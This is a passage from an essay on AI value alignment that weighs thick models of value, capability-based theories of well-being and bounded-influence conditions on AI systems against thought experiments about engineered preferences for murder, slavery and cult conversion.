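The assistant's refusal would last only as long as the standards did. If the people who like murder can renegotiate the standards, all of them, including the future victims, may agree to remove the rule against it. If they can't, somebody must have decided that agreements made before the reprogramming take priority. Slavery raises a similar question about who takes part. A negotiation among slaveholders in 1800 would have produced assistants that helped to run plantations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would include all relevant stakeholders,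 but people who defended slavery denied that the enslaved had any claim to take part.

### Recording why people want things

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a ranking of options contains too little information. It may show that a man puts his career above his friends, but not whether he does so because he is ambitious or because other people pressure him. It also can't show whether the rejection of slavery was progress or an arbitrary change of taste. The usual fixes, such as asking what someone would prefer with full information, depend on judgements about what counts as full information, and the ranking doesn't contain those judgements.

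They recommend "thick" models of value, which represent what a value is about and how people justify it. In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model tries to find out what people think someone should pay attention to when making the choice, since asking which outcome they prefer would mostly divide them.

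Thick models can also include a test of improvement. A new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or an omission. It may also explain how to handle a conflict between two older values. For example, honesty and tact sometimes conflict, and respect for the other person may explain when each should give way.

This test fits the end of slavery well, because a principle of human dignity that covers everyone corrects one that left out the enslaved. It also answers Ord better than requiring approval of each step does. The woman at 20 may dislike the values she will have at 60, but if each change corrected a mistake, someone could explain the mistakes to her.

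In McCabe's case, the reprogramming seems to fail the test, because it gave people a desire to kill without correcting any error in their concern for life. But the people who now like murder might say that their old values had omitted the joy of killing and being killed. Answering them means explaining why that joy doesn't justify a death, which requires a judgement about what is good. Edelman and colleagues hope to specify the structure of values without imposing any single vision of a good life, but structure alone may not be enough to rule out murder. They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

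### What people are able to do

Capability accounts make that kind of judgement openly. Edelman and colleagues cite London and Heidari's formal account of AI assistance, which follows Sen and Nussbaum in defining well-being by what people are able to do and be rather than by what they prefer. It distinguishes trivial help from help that advances a person's plans for her life.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* defines the value of a system by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Some capabilities have critical thresholds, and gains in others can't make up for falling below them. The theory also counts people's agency and how the benefits are distributed.

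This theory gives the firmest answer to McCabe. A dead person has no capabilities, so a system that followed the theory could not count a murder as a benefit, however much the killer and the victim wanted it. Creating more people to murder would be worse. Slavery is also wrong under the theory, whether or not slaveholders approved of the change.

The theory is less helpful on whether to reprogram people back. They would gain the capability to live in safety, but the system would override their agency to provide it. The theory needs a legitimate procedure for setting the thresholds and weighing gains and losses like these, so it still leaves open what counts as legitimate. It also gives little guidance on harmless changes. Elsa loves jazz just as Daniel does, and if the cult left her health and freedom intact when it finished, her capabilities might be no worse than his. It would then be hard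 to explain what was wrong with the cult's methods in terms of a lost capability.

### Limits on influence

The limits that *Constructive Alignment* places on a system's influence combine several of these ideas. The system must meet five conditions:

- It does not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person, judging by her preferences at the end of the period, does not regret how things went.
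- Her preferences stay reasonably close to what they would have been under some baseline policy.
- Her factual errors about things that affect her preferences are not expected to grow.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it keeps her future options open.

The third condition has a formula. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences the system is expected to produce and those the baseline would produce. The system must satisfy

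Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B limits the total influence and δ limits the influence at any one time. Because the total adds up every step, it penalises changes that last. If a tutor's influence leaves a pupil one unit fonder of reading, and B is 10, the tutor exceeds the limit on the eleventh step, even though the pupil has changed only once. The choice of baseline can prevent this. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education the baseline might be a human tutor, so a love of reading that a human tutor would also have produced would not count.

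The limits would stop an AI from making people like murder, at least if the baseline left their preferences alone. They work badly if somebody else has made people like murder before the AI arrives. Leaving those people alone would then leave them wanting to kill, and curing them would count as a large influence. They would not regret the deaths, and the condition about factual errors does not cover moral disagreement. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when people's existing preferences involve violence, addiction or discrimination. It says that deciding which changes are improvements requires further commitments about value.

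The condition about keeping options open might still protect the victims, since death removes all of a person's options. But it applies only when the system is unsure what people want, and the reprogrammed people may be consistent and completely certain. Designers would have to tell the system to treat the reprogramming as a reason for doubt. It could then prevent the murders while people tried to find out what they would have wanted without the reprogramming.
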